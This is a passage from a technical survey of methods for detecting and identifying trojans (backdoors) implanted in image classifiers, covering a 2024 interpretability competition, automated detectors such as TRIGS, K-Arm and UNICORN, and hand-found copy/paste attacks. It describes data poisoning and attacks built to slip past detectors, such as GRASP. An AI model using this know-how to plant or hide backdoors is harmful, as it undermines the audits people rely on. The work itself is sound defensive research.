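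Anyone who sees a photograph with a smiley pasted onto it can pick the smiley without a heatmap, so giving people the heatmaps in the same survey would not be a comparable test. Casper told Filan that someone who already has such images might do better to just examine them. Heatmaps may be more useful for other purposes, such as investigating which part of the input a model relied on in an accident or a disputed hiring decision. A more comparable test would hide everything in the photograph except the regions a method ranks highest, then ask people to choose among the same eight options. Running the same test on the edge detector would show how much of the recognition depends on information from the network.

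## The 2024 competition: four new methods and four undisclosed trojans

In September 2023, Casper and colleagues opened their benchmark to other researchers through a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The main task was to beat the 49% recognition rate from the survey that combined all nine tools. Under MIT CSAIL's rules, entrants had six months to submit their code and ten machine-generated images, or other media such as text, for each of the 12 trojans. The organizers then showed the material to 100 people and asked the same multiple-choice questions as before. The best entry won $4,000.

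The other task was to identify the triggers of the four trojans that Casper and colleagues had kept secret. Entrants knew that the triggers were natural features and that the target classes were lawn mower, drum, coho salmon and punching bag. They could use any method but had only one guess per trigger. There was a $1,000 prize for each trigger, shared by everyone who identified it.

The secret trojans were the stricter test of a search method, because entrants knew the other 12 triggers during development and could adjust their settings until the output resembled the trigger, such as a fork. The two tasks also differed in who interpreted the output. In the survey, it was people who knew nothing about the method, while researchers looking for the secret triggers could interpret their own results and follow up on hints.

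*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* advised entrants to try strong priors and varied images, and noted that captions were allowed. The four featured entries followed this advice to different degrees.

### RFLA-Gen2

A team at UNIST, a South Korean university, entered RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of RFLA-Gen. Like the original, it fine-tunes BigGAN to produce adversarial patches and penalizes those that resemble the target class. It then ranks the patches from several training runs by how confidently the network assigns the patched photographs to the target class, and keeps the best.

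The main addition is a comparison with a clean network. The team reasoned that a trojan may also affect classes that look like its trigger. If a network has learned to label spoons as lawn mowers, for example, it may give photographs of ladles a slightly higher probability of being lawn mowers than a clean network would. One way to measure this for a class c and a target class t is

D(c) = average over photographs x of class c of [p_trojaned(t|x) − p_clean(t|x)]

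A large D means that the trojan has made a class easier to confuse with the target. For natural-feature triggers, the team checked whether the trojaned network assigned a generated patch to a class with a large D. In the example, a patch that the network labels "ladle" would pass this check. A patch labelled "chainsaw" would probably fail, because a clean network may already treat chainsaws as somewhat similar to lawn mowers, which would leave D close to zero.

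### FEUD

Hayden Moore, David Shriver and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute entered Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD). It begins with an adversarial patch, describes it in words, and redraws it as a more realistic picture.

For the patch, the program optimizes pixels to raise the probability of the target class. Schematically, it solves

minimize over p:  ℓ(p, t) + λ₁ S(p, t) + λ₂ TV(p) − λ₃ C(p)

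where ℓ is the average classification loss on photographs containing the patch p, S is the patch's similarity to the target class, TV is total variation and C is contrast. The similarity term is there to keep the search from drawing a cicada when it should be drawing a fork. To measure similarity, the code by Moore and Shriver uses five pictures that show typical features of the target class. By default it makes patches of 64 × 64 pixels, the same size as the benchmark's own patch triggers.

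Next, a captioning tool based on CLIP describes the patch in a sentence. A diffusion model then redraws the patch with the caption as a guide. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. To redraw an existing image, a program usually first mixes it with random noise ε:

pₛ = √αₛ · p + √(1 − αₛ) · ε

The model then removes the noise step by step, filling in details that suit the caption. The closer αₛ is to 1, the more of the original patch survives. When αₛ is near 0, the result depends almost entirely on the caption, so a wrong caption can produce a detailed picture of the wrong object.

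### Prototype Generation

Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow relied on much weaker priors. Their method, Prototype Generation, directly optimizes the pixels of a whole image, with only random transformations, such as shifts and rotations, and a light penalty on fine-grained patterns. They wanted the images to activate the network's layers much as natural images do. The method also generates several images at once and rewards differences between them.

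Because maximizing the target logit tended to hide trojans behind stronger natural features, Tagade and Rumbelow replaced it with a cosine similarity. If the similarity is between the activations φ(x) in the second-to-last layer and the target class's weights wₜ, it is easy to see why this could help. Apart from a constant, the logit is

wₜ · φ(x) = |wₜ| |φ(x)| cos(wₜ, φ(x))

It therefore increases with the total strength of the activations and also depends on their direction. The cosine depends only on direction and is highest when each feature is present in proportion to its weight.

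Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights for "cicada" are 4 for insect wings and 3 for forks, and that an image's activations can total at most 10. An image of wings alone gets a logit of 40, while one with 5.7 units of wings and 4.3 of forks gets about 36, so maximizing the logit removes the forks. The cosine is 0.8 for wings alone and 1 for the mixture, so maximizing the cosine keeps the forks.

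The change helped only partly. Tagade and Rumbelow still saw natural features dominate some images, and they expect that finding trojans reliably would take larger sets of images and careful tuning of the diversity reward. They think this could make the method hard to use on a large scale.

### TextCAVs

Angus Nicolson's entry, TextCAVs, tests how strongly a network associates a class with words such as "fork" or "sandwich", and produces no images.

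The method builds on concept activation vectors, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced. To get a vector for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and points towards the striped examples. An analyst looking for an unknown trigger would have to collect photographs for every concept worth testing.

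Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, avoid this by starting from CLIP's embedding of a word. They train two linear maps between CLIP and the classifier under audit. The map h converts CLIP embeddings into the classifier's activations, and g converts them back. For an image with CLIP embedding u and classifier activations φ, and a text with CLIP embedding s, the training loss is

|h(u) − φ|² + |g(φ) − u|² + |h(g(φ)) − φ| + |g(h(u)) − u| + |g(h(s)) − s|

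The first two terms require each map to predict what the other model computes for the same image. The other three require an embedding to be recovered after it is mapped to the other model's space and back. Text needs this round-trip check because the classifier accepts only images, so it produces no activations to compare with h(s).

After training, the vector for "fork" is v = h(s), where s is CLIP's embedding of the word. The network's sensitivity to the concept is the rate at which the target logit rises as its activations move in the direction v. In the second-to-last layer, that rate is simply

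S(fork, t) = wₜ · v

and an analyst can compute it for thousands of words without running the classifier on any more images.

The highest-scoring words for a class usually describe the class itself. For "cellphone", an ordinary ResNet-50 gave words such as "mp3 player", "phone case" and "cordless phone". In the benchmark's network, "sandwich" would have to compete with all of these. Nicolson therefore subtracted the scores of a clean ImageNet network:

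D(c, t) = S_trojaned(c, t) − S_clean(c, t)

Suppose "phone case" scores 9 in the clean network and 8.5 in the trojaned one, while "sandwich" scores −1 in the clean network and 5 in the trojaned one. The trojaned network still scores "phone case" higher, but ranking by the change in score puts "sandwich" first, because its score rose by 6 while the score for "phone case" fell by 0.5.

Nicolson got the words by asking a language model to list terms related to each ImageNet class, then removing duplicates and wordy entries. The method can find a trigger only if the list includes a suitable word or a person thinks to add one.

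It should also have difficulty with class-universal trojans such as the green star, because S is the same for every photograph, whether or not it shows a wallet.

### The survey results

RFLA-Gen2 came first in the survey with a new record, followed by FEUD, TextCAVs and Prototype Generation. Casper and colleagues report that none of the four dominated another, so each of the others presumably beat RFLA-Gen2 on at least one trojan.

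*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme on trojans, gives FEUD's captions and recognition rates. The table paraphrases the captions and adds the 2023 survey's rates for ordinary adversarial patches, because FEUD's first step is similar.

| Trigger | What FEUD's caption described | FEUD | Adversarial patch |
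|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | A yellow object with a face | 82% | 26% |
| Clownfish | A clownfish in water | 92% | 54% |
| Green star | A green star-shaped object | 45% | 63% |
| Strawberry | A piece of fruit with a bite missing | 17% | 49% |
| Jaguar | A dog on grass with a toy | 13% | 22% |
| Elephant skin | A plate of food with bananas | 5% | 3% |
| Jellybeans | A dog in a basket with a cake | 27% | 33% |
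| Wood grain | Birds on a tree branch | 5% | 14% |
| Fork | A fork on a plate | 85% | 90% |
| Apple | Hands holding a blue and green object | 3% | 1% |
| Sandwich | A hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% | 3% |
| Donut | Three donuts in a bag | 76% | 6% |

FEUD came second with an average of 45%, so RFLA-Gen2 must have been the only entry to beat the old record of 49%. The choice of trojans alone gives FEUD's average a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so FEUD might well have beaten that record with a different set of 12 trojans.

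FEUD averaged 59% on patch trojans, 63% on natural-feature trojans and 12.5% on style trojans, which is equal to chance. Reese and colleagues say that its developers designed it mainly for patches and that it struggled with the other types. It did struggle with styles, but among the natural-feature trojans it struggled only with the apple and averaged 83% on the other three.

FEUD averages about 15 points higher than ordinary adversarial patches, and the improvement comes from the sandwich, donut, smiley and clownfish triggers. No other trigger gained more than two points, and the green star lost 18 and the strawberry 32. Like FEUD, RFLA-Perturb gained on the two universal patch trojans and lost on the two class-universal ones. FEUD's rates add little evidence for this pattern, because both methods were tested on these same four trojans. FEUD's first step also differs from the older patch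 method, so the diffusion model may not be responsible for the changes.

The caption correctly said "green star", but most people still chose another option, which suggests that they saw the pictures without the captions. Here the caption would have been more useful to an auditor than the redrawn patch.

### Realistic pictures of the wrong thing

The apple result shows a risk of redrawing a patch with a diffusion model, which can make the patch look real even if it can't recover an apple missing from the patch and caption. Only 3% of people picked the apple, so the pictures must have led them to other options. The mistake probably arose in the first step, because ordinary adversarial patches did just as badly on the apple and FEUD's caption, written before the redrawing, already described a blue and green object.

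The patch for the jaguar trojan may have shown features of the target class despite the penalty on similarity. The target, the vizsla, is a breed of dog, and the caption described a dog. That caption would prompt the diffusion model to draw a dog, and an auditor would see a clear picture of a dog and learn nothing about the trojan. Similarly, the caption for the elephant-skin trojan, whose target is ice cream, described a plate of food.

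A viewer who sees static like TABOR's can tell that the search may have failed, but a failure is harder to notice when the picture is realistic. None of FEUD's three steps tests the redrawn picture on the classifier. Pasting it into new photographs and classifying them would show whether it still has the intended effect after the redrawing. A picture of a dog might pass this test only because dogs resemble vizslas.

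### The four secret triggers

Casper and colleagues revealed the secret triggers after the competition. The attack success rates are in brackets:

| Method | Spoon → lawn mower (24.2%) | Carrot → drum (32.2%) | Chair → coho salmon (17.6%) | Potted plant → punching bag (40.0%) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
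| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

Hieu Minh Nguyen made the SNAFUE guesses with the existing tool, which the rules allowed for this task. The organizers list only successful entries, so the table may leave out people who found none of the triggers.

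They accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" as correct. Both are ImageNet classes, which fits RFLA-Gen2's method of comparing generated patches with classes that the trojan has made easier to confuse with the target. The method's guesses can be close but inexact because the triggers, "spoon" and "potted plant", are not ImageNet classes.

These methods can evidently find even weak trojans like these, at least when the user knows the target class. The chair trojan works on fewer than one image in five, yet four of the five entries found it. Only three found the potted plant trojan, although its success rate is more than twice as high.

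Entrants may also have had an unintended hint. All eight natural-feature triggers in the network, secret and disclosed, are among the 80 object categories of COCO, a common dataset for training object detectors. Someone who noticed that the four disclosed triggers (forks, apples, sandwiches and donuts) were all on that list could have narrowed the search for the secret ones to the other 76 categories. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

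The survey ranking did not predict success on this task well. TextCAVs came third in the survey but found all four secret triggers, and Prototype Generation came last but found three. One reason may be that all the secret triggers were natural features, while a third of the survey concerned styles. The researchers were probably also better than survey participants at interpreting their own methods' output. For example, Prototype Generation's images may be easier to interpret for someone who knows which features of the target class to ignore.

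TextCAVs' success also shows that finding a trigger doesn't always require a picture of it. Once the maps are trained, testing a new idea takes only a word or short description, while SNAFUE requires a suitable photograph. Synthesized images are still useful when nobody has thought of the right word, or when the trigger is a texture or shape that is hard to name.

### The advantage of a clean reference model

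RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs were the only entries that found all four triggers, and the only ones that compared the trojaned network with a clean one. The other three entries together made seven correct guesses out of 12.

Three of the five wrong guesses suggest why the comparison helps. Boxing gloves often appear in photographs with punching bags, and barrels and baskets look rather like drums. An ordinary network would probably associate these things with the target classes too, so subtracting its scores should push them down the list. Of the other two guesses, the Christmas tree may be a near miss because it looks like a plant, while the white dog has no obvious connection with either a chair or a salmon.

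FEUD is also meant to exclude features of the target class, but it relies on five pictures. A clean network was trained on more than a thousand images of drums, so it can reveal associations that five pictures don't show. It also shows how strong each association normally is, so the comparison can detect an increase even when a trigger is already slightly associated with its target.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that using a reference model helps. The entries differed in many other ways, and none of the teams reported how well its method found the secret triggers without the clean network. For TextCAVs, it would be easy to get this result by ranking the words by S alone and checking how far down the list "carrot" or "chair" falls.

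The competition also offered nearly ideal conditions for the comparison, because the trojaned network was a fine-tuned ImageNet ResNet-50 and clean networks of this kind are freely available. An auditor of a company's private model may have no similar clean model. The comparison can also miss a flaw that the reference model shares. If two ordinary ImageNet networks both associated bird feeders with hummingbirds, for example, their scores would differ little and the feeder would not stand out.

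### A chest X-ray test and further work on styles

Nicolson and colleagues later tested TextCAVs on a medical classifier with a different kind of implanted flaw. They used MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays with written reports. They removed from the training set all patients who had a collapsed lung but no support device such as a tube or pacemaker, so every remaining example of a collapsed lung came from a patient with a device. They trained one network on this biased set and another on the full set, then used 5,000 sentences from the reports as concepts.

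Of the 50 sentences that scored highest for "collapsed lung" in the biased network, 44 referred to support devices and two to the condition. In the standard network, 13 of the top 50 referred to devices and 28 to the condition. An auditor might notice the problem from the biased network alone, since so few of its top sentences are about a collapsed lung.

A test set with the same bias as the training data would have hidden the biased network's weakness. The researchers measured how well each network ranked patients with a collapsed lung above those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ordinary test images, the biased network scored 0.68 and the standard one scored 0.73. On test images with the bias, the biased network scored 0.81.

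The 13 device sentences in the standard network are harder to interpret, because that network may also rely on devices to some extent, or the maps between the two models may be inaccurate. Nicolson and colleagues could not tell which, so a surprising word or sentence from TextCAVs still needs to be checked on images.

Style trojans remained the main unsolved part of the benchmark after the competition. In November 2024, members of the winning team presented *Style Trigger Visualization via GAN and Style Transfer Networks for Robust AI* (Yun, Jung and colleagues, 2024) at a Korean data mining conference. Adding style transfer to an image generator makes sense here because Casper and colleagues used style transfer to make the style triggers.

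## Telling a trojaned model from a clean one by automated comparison

In the benchmark and the competition, everyone knew that the network was faulty and which classes were the targets. An auditor who downloads a classifier must first find out whether anything is wrong with it. If images synthesized from faulty networks differ measurably from those synthesized from clean ones, a program could flag a suspicious network before anyone tries to identify a trigger.

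### Caricatures of normal and faulty networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested this idea on 24 faulty ResNet-50s and 12 normal ones, which served as reference models and differed from one another only in their random training seed. Ten of the faults usually lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, for example because the network had trained on very noisy images. The other 14 were subtler. Six networks had trojans, four had trained on photographs with the class number printed in a corner, three had trained without one of the 1,000 classes, and one had trained on photographs with blurred faces.

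The study covered four saliency methods and one synthesis method, the caricature, which exaggerates what a layer of the network picks up in a photograph. If f(x) stands for the layer's activations on photograph x, the caricature is

x* = arg max over x′ of f(x′) · f(x)

The dot product grows both when the activations for x′ match the pattern of those for x and when they get stronger, which produces the exaggeration. The search uses the same kinds of penalties and random transformations as other feature visualization methods. It needs a photograph to start from but no target class.

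Denain and Steinhardt made caricatures of the same photograph with the network under audit and with each reference model. They measured the distance d between two caricatures with LPIPS, which compares images by their activations in another trained network and agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. If z is the audited network's caricature and z₁ to z₁₂ are the reference models', the anomaly score is

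A = (average of d(z, zᵢ) over all i) / (average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs i < j)

Suppose, with made-up distances, that there are only three reference models and their caricatures lie 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 apart, an average of 0.45. The audited network's caricature lies 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 from theirs, an average of 0.55, so its score is 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. Dividing each reference model's average distance from the other two by the same 0.45 gives scores of 0.94, 1.00 and 1.06.

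The researchers averaged the scores over 50 photographs and, for caricatures, over seven layers. They counted a network as detected if its average was higher than every reference model's, as 1.22 is in the example. With 12 reference models, another normal network would have the highest average about one time in 13, so a single detection is weak evidence. Averaging can also hide a fault that affects few images. If one photograph scored 3 and the other 49 scored 1, the average would be 1.04.

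The table shows how many networks each method detected. The last three columns are saliency methods, and the fourth saliency method did as well as Grad-CAM.

| Fault | Networks | Caricatures | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that usually lower accuracy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Trojan | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Printed class number | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
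| Class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures detected all six trojaned networks even though the 50 photographs were ordinary test images without triggers. Implanting the trojans must therefore have changed how the networks process ordinary photographs. This effect may depend on how heavily the attacker poisons the data. Half of these trojans were implanted by poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data, at least 900 times the rate for the patch trojans in the 12-trojan benchmark. Detecting all six also depended on averaging over layers, since no single layer detected more than five. Averaging detected five with a version of LPIPS based on a different network.

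The missing classes were hard to detect partly because 50 random photographs have only about a 5% chance of including a given class. Without a photograph of the missing class, the caricatures could differ only if leaving out that class had changed the network's features more generally. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that classes share most features, so omitting one has little effect on them.

They also tested whether the anomaly score could pick out the images that a fault affects. For most of the subtle faults, they mixed 40 ordinary photographs with 40 affected ones, such as photographs with the trigger added, and measured how often an affected image scored higher than an ordinary one. Chance is 50%, and they treated 40% to 60% as indistinguishable from chance.

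Caricatures mostly did poorly. They ranked the relevant images higher 32% to 67% of the time for missing classes and 39% to 77% for printed class numbers, depending on the layer and the network. The last of the seven layers did better on trojans, at 69% to 93%, but used alone it had detected none of the six trojaned networks. A middle layer that had detected five of them ranked trigger images higher only 50% to 56% of the time, which is close to chance. The last layer may react mainly when the trigger is present, while the middle layer may differ slightly on every photograph. The saliency methods ranked trigger images higher at least 94% of the time, but an auditor who already has such images needs much less help.

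Denain and Steinhardt call both tests easy, so failing them is more informative than passing. Real networks differ in design and training settings as well as random seed, which would make a faulty one stand out less. The second test also supplied the affected images, which an auditor would have to think of. A new kind of model may also have no normal versions to compare it with.

### TRIGS and vision transformers

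Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *TRIGS*, replace the fixed distance measure with a trained detector. For each class k, their method synthesizes two images, one that makes the logit zₖ as high as possible and one that makes it as low as possible:

x⁺ = arg max over x of [zₖ(x) − R(x)]

x⁻ = arg min over x of [zₖ(x) + R(x)]

The penalty R favours smooth images with small pixel values. An ImageNet model gives 2,000 such images, which form its signature. Hussein and colleagues make signatures for many clean and trojaned models and train another network to tell the two groups apart. To save computation, they can also reduce the signature to 33 statistics per pixel position, such as the average and the median across the images.

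Minimizing logits may help reveal a trojan. If a network labels anything with a smiley as "bullfrog", adding a smiley may be the easiest way to lower the logit for "teapot" or any of the other 998 classes. The trigger could then leave traces in many of the images synthesized this way. When an auditor maximizes the "bullfrog" logit instead, the features of real frogs also raise it, so they may appear in place of the trigger.

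The researchers tested the method on 1,200 vision transformers, half of them trojaned. A vision transformer cuts a photograph into small squares and repeatedly exchanges information among all of them, whereas a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 starts by combining neighbouring pixels and works up to the whole image. Each trojaned model had its own trigger, a 32 × 32 pixel square of random colour blotches, placed at random positions in 1% of the training photographs. The researchers trained the detector on 1,000 of the models and used it to classify the other 200.

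The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. MM-BD looks for a class whose logit can exceed all others by an unusually large margin. K-Arm is a fast form of trigger inversion.

| Method | CIFAR-10, convolutional, 10 classes | Tiny ImageNet, convolutional, 200 classes | ImageNet, transformer, 1,000 classes |
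|---|---|---|---|
| TRIGS, both kinds of image | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| TRIGS, maximizing only | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| TRIGS, minimizing only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| TRIGS, pixel statistics | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| MM-BD | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| K-Arm | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Minimizing worked better than maximizing on all three sets, although the tools in the 12-trojan benchmark all try to raise the response of a class or neuron. This study did not test whether minimized images would also help people name a trigger.

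The other methods did little better than chance on the transformers. Hussein and colleagues suspect that trojaned transformers lack the unusual margin that MM-BD is designed to detect. This is plausible because MM-BD was perfect on Tiny ImageNet, but the increase from 200 to 1,000 classes may also have contributed. The architecture explains less of K-Arm's failure, because K-Arm was already weak on the convolutional networks in this comparison.

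TRIGS had an advantage over both methods because its detector was trained on 500 trojaned transformers with triggers made the same way. The ImageNet results don't show whether it would detect a trojan triggered by a fork or a jellybean style. In smaller experiments on Tiny ImageNet, training on 250 models worked nearly as well as training on 1,000, but 100 were sometimes too few. When the audited models had a different architecture from the training models, the AUC fell to between 0.8 and 0.9.

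With both kinds of image, TRIGS classified 87% of the transformers correctly in a set where half were trojaned. Trojans are presumably much rarer among downloaded models. If one model in 100 had a trojan and TRIGS were right 87% of the time for both clean and trojaned models, only about 6% of the models it flagged would be trojaned.

### Trigger inversion across many classes

In their report on TrojAI, a US government programme, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful way of detecting trojans in the programme's competitions. In five image classification rounds whose results they list, the best inversion method had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.93. The classifiers had to recognize artificial traffic signs placed on street scenes, and in an early round they had only 5 to 25 classes.

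Scanning an ImageNet model takes much more work, because Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each of the 1,000 possible target classes. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, report that this takes more than 55 hours. Their method, K-Arm, starts a short search for every class and then keeps choosing which one to continue. It gives each class a priority of

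(s₁ − s)/t + β/s

where s₁ is the size of the first working trigger it found for the class, s is the current size, t is the time spent so far and β is a constant of 100,000. (The paper prints the first difference the other way round, which would penalize progress and is probably a slip.) Suppose one class's trigger has shrunk from 3,000 to 1,000 in ten seconds, and another's from 1,500 to 1,200. Their priorities are 300 and 113, so the program continues with the first class even though its trigger started out larger. In 30% of rounds it picks a class at random, which gives a slow starter another chance.

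On ImageNet, K-Arm saves most of its computation in an earlier step that keeps only classes whose logit is in the top quarter for at least 65% of clean images. This can reduce 1,000 candidates to 20. The step works if a trojaned network slightly favours the target label even on clean photographs, which may happen because the poisoned training photographs show all sorts of objects with that label. A lightly poisoned network might not favour the label enough.

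On seven trojaned and seven clean ImageNet networks, K-Arm with this step classified all 14 correctly and took 224 seconds per network. Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours and was right 71% of the time. K-Arm can also search for trojans that act on only one source class, which requires choosing among 999,000 pairs of source and target classes. With an added check for natural features, it correctly classified six networks with such trojans and seven clean ones in a little over an hour each. These test sets are small, and K-Arm did much worse in the comparison by Hussein and colleagues, so its accuracy seems to depend heavily on the trojans and the setup.

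### Triggers that are not patches

K-Arm still looks for a small, fixed patch. Wang and colleagues, who had criticized that assumption, developed FeatureRE, which searches the classifier's internal activations instead. It trains a small network to alter photographs and looks for a few internal neurons that take nearly the same values on every altered photograph. If those values produce the target class more than 80% of the time, regardless of the other neurons' values, FeatureRE reports a trojan.

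In a test with Instagram-style image filters as triggers, FeatureRE detected 18 of 20 trojaned networks and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean ones. K-Arm detected none of the trojaned networks. These networks had only ten classes. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, FeatureRE judged nine of ten networks correctly. An attacker who knows the method can train a network to mix trojan features with ordinary ones. In one test, this reduced FeatureRE's accuracy from 98% to 65% but also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by about seven points.

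Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, extend the formula for pasting a trigger into a photograph:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · Δ)

The function φ converts the photograph into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the photograph unchanged, the formula is the same as in Neural Cleanse. If φ splits the photograph into waves, replacing a few of them can change the whole photograph. UNICORN trains two networks to act as φ and φ⁻¹ while it searches for the mask m and the pattern Δ.

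On three convolutional ImageNet networks, UNICORN's reconstructed triggers worked on 85.5% to 99.9% of images, depending on the network and the attack. The attacks included patches, filters and slight warping of the picture. UNICORN may be unable to reconstruct the style trojans in the 12-trojan benchmark, because it requires an altered photograph to remain visually similar to the original, and style transfer sometimes destroyed most of the original. An auditor could relax this requirement, but Wang and colleagues found that without it the main content of the altered photographs became hard to recognize.

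Attackers can also target the search. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, an attack that changes how the network responds around the trigger so that gradient-based searches miss it but the trojan still works.

### Natural triggers and false alarms

A search can also find a working trigger in a clean network. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) show one for a downloaded ImageNet classifier. It is a 25 × 25 pixel patch, about 1% of the picture, with something like the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird. When pasted into a corner, it makes the classifier label 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean networks in TrojAI's second round had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from implanted ones. Allowing larger triggers made the problem worse. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, the inversion tool ABS could report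 trojans in more than 400 of these clean networks.

Ex-Ray filters out such findings by comparing two sets of neurons. It first looks for the smallest set for which swapping activations between photographs of hummingbirds and juncos also swaps the labels. It then finds the corresponding set for hummingbirds with and without the patch. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch probably consists of junco features, and Ex-Ray dismisses it. A purple polygon that had the same effect should involve different neurons, so Ex-Ray would keep it as a suspected trojan.

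In tests with ABS, the filter removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms, but it also increased the number of missed trojans by up to 30%. K-Arm's check for natural features is simpler. If two classes look alike, a small patch should be able to change the label in either direction, whereas an implanted trojan usually works in only one direction. Adding this check raised K-Arm's accuracy on three TrojAI rounds from 75–80% to 89–91%.

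Liu and colleagues note that a natural trigger linking two dissimilar classes may reveal a bias in the training data. An auditor interested in ordinary flaws as well as trojans should therefore examine the triggers the filter discards.

Reese and colleagues took each TrojAI team's best detector and counted the clean networks that at least half of these detectors misjudged. In most of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean networks. In the second round they were only two out of 72, so the best detectors had apparently learned to ignore most natural triggers. In some rounds, the misjudged networks tended to be ones trained more strongly against adversarial manipulation, but many others with the same training were judged correctly.

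The programme's evaluators looked for natural triggers directly by optimizing adversarial patches on clean and trojaned traffic-sign classifiers. They tried three patch sizes, placing the patches on the sign or in the background, and examined the small on-sign patches that worked more than 80% of the time on trojaned networks. When the source class had an implanted trigger, 73% of these patches changed the label to that trigger's target. For source classes without one, 18% produced the target label of some implanted trigger. Most patches that reproduced a trojan's label change also looked like its trigger. This is encouraging for patch methods, although a traffic-sign classifier has far fewer classes and features than an ImageNet model.

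After the evaluators excluded patches that shared a source or target class with an implanted trigger, the remaining patches had similar success rates on clean and trojaned networks. Large patches worked well on both. Plain black or random noise patches did much worse than optimized ones, so covering part of the image doesn't by itself explain the effect. Implanted triggers worked nearly every time, while small patches on clean networks were less reliable. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the programme's scores but could still matter in practice. For an auditor, a patch that works on some images is therefore weak evidence of a trojan, especially if the patch is large.

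### Why detection does not imply identification

A detector can correctly tell a trojaned model from a clean one without producing anything a person could interpret. Neural Cleanse scores a class by the size of its recovered mask, so a mask that looks like a smiley face gets the same score as a speckled one with the same total opacity. TRIGS turns 2,000 images into a single score. Detectors that analyse only a network's weights, the other main approach in TrojAI, give a probability but no trigger.

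TABOR detected trojaned networks well in one test, but people rarely recognized the triggers in its images in another. Shen and colleagues found that it correctly classified 80% of the networks in TrojAI's first round. In the 12-trojan survey, people picked the right trigger from its images only 18% of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable because the networks and triggers were different.

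The UNICORN paper acknowledges that its reconstructed triggers, like those of Neural Cleanse, may activate the trojan even though they differ from the implanted ones. In the traffic-sign study, one patch on a sign caused the same label change as a trojan whose real trigger was an image filter. An auditor who reported that patch as the trigger would have identified the right target class but the wrong trigger.

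To measure identification, researchers could show people the images from TRIGS or UNICORN and ask the same eight-option questions as in the survey, with images from clean networks as a control. In practice, Reese and colleagues suggest screening models quickly by their weights, then using trigger inversion to look for evidence in the suspicious ones. They also say future research needs to produce findings that human operators can interpret.

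## Finding flaws that nobody implanted

When researchers look for flaws in an ordinary ImageNet classifier, they have no known trigger to check their guesses against. If a synthesized image suggests that the network mistakes baseballs for sharks, they have to test the idea on photographs. They have done this by pasting objects into pictures, adding noise to parts of pictures, and collecting photographs that show only the suspected feature.

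### Copy/paste attacks found by hand

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from 2014. They ran a million training photographs through it and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged the million activation vectors on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average v, they synthesized an image by maximizing

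(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (|h| |v|)ⁿ = (h · v) cos(h, v)ⁿ

where h is the activation vector the image produces. A larger n gives more weight to the direction of the activations and less to their strength.

They also estimated how much each cell supports each class, which let them compare two similar classes. One image that favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" showed something round, shiny and metallic that the network associated most strongly with "steam locomotive". The network seems to use features of locomotives to recognize air tanks. An image that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like the red stitching on a baseball, but also like a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

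The researchers then pasted real objects into photographs. A small baseball changed the classifier's label for a grey whale to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan shifted the classifier's prediction towards "wok", though less strongly.

In a larger test, Carter and colleagues tried ten patches per attack on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches produced the intended label in about two out of five photographs. This rose to one in two when they used the most effective size and corner for each photograph, but that choice requires seeing the results first, so two in five is the fairer figure. They also compared the patches with random noise to check whether covering part of the object was enough to change the label. They tested only one network and point out that many comparisons between classes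 don't lead to a working patch.

In their 2021 work on feature-level adversaries, Casper and colleagues used the same kind of test for the traffic light that made the classifier label a bee as a fly. They also found that a blue object could make it label an Indian elephant as an African one. When they maximized the two elephant classes directly, the African elephant images were no bluer than the Indian ones. The two animals share most of their features, and images made this way mainly show those shared features. A patch optimized on photographs of Indian elephants only has to add the features that change the label.

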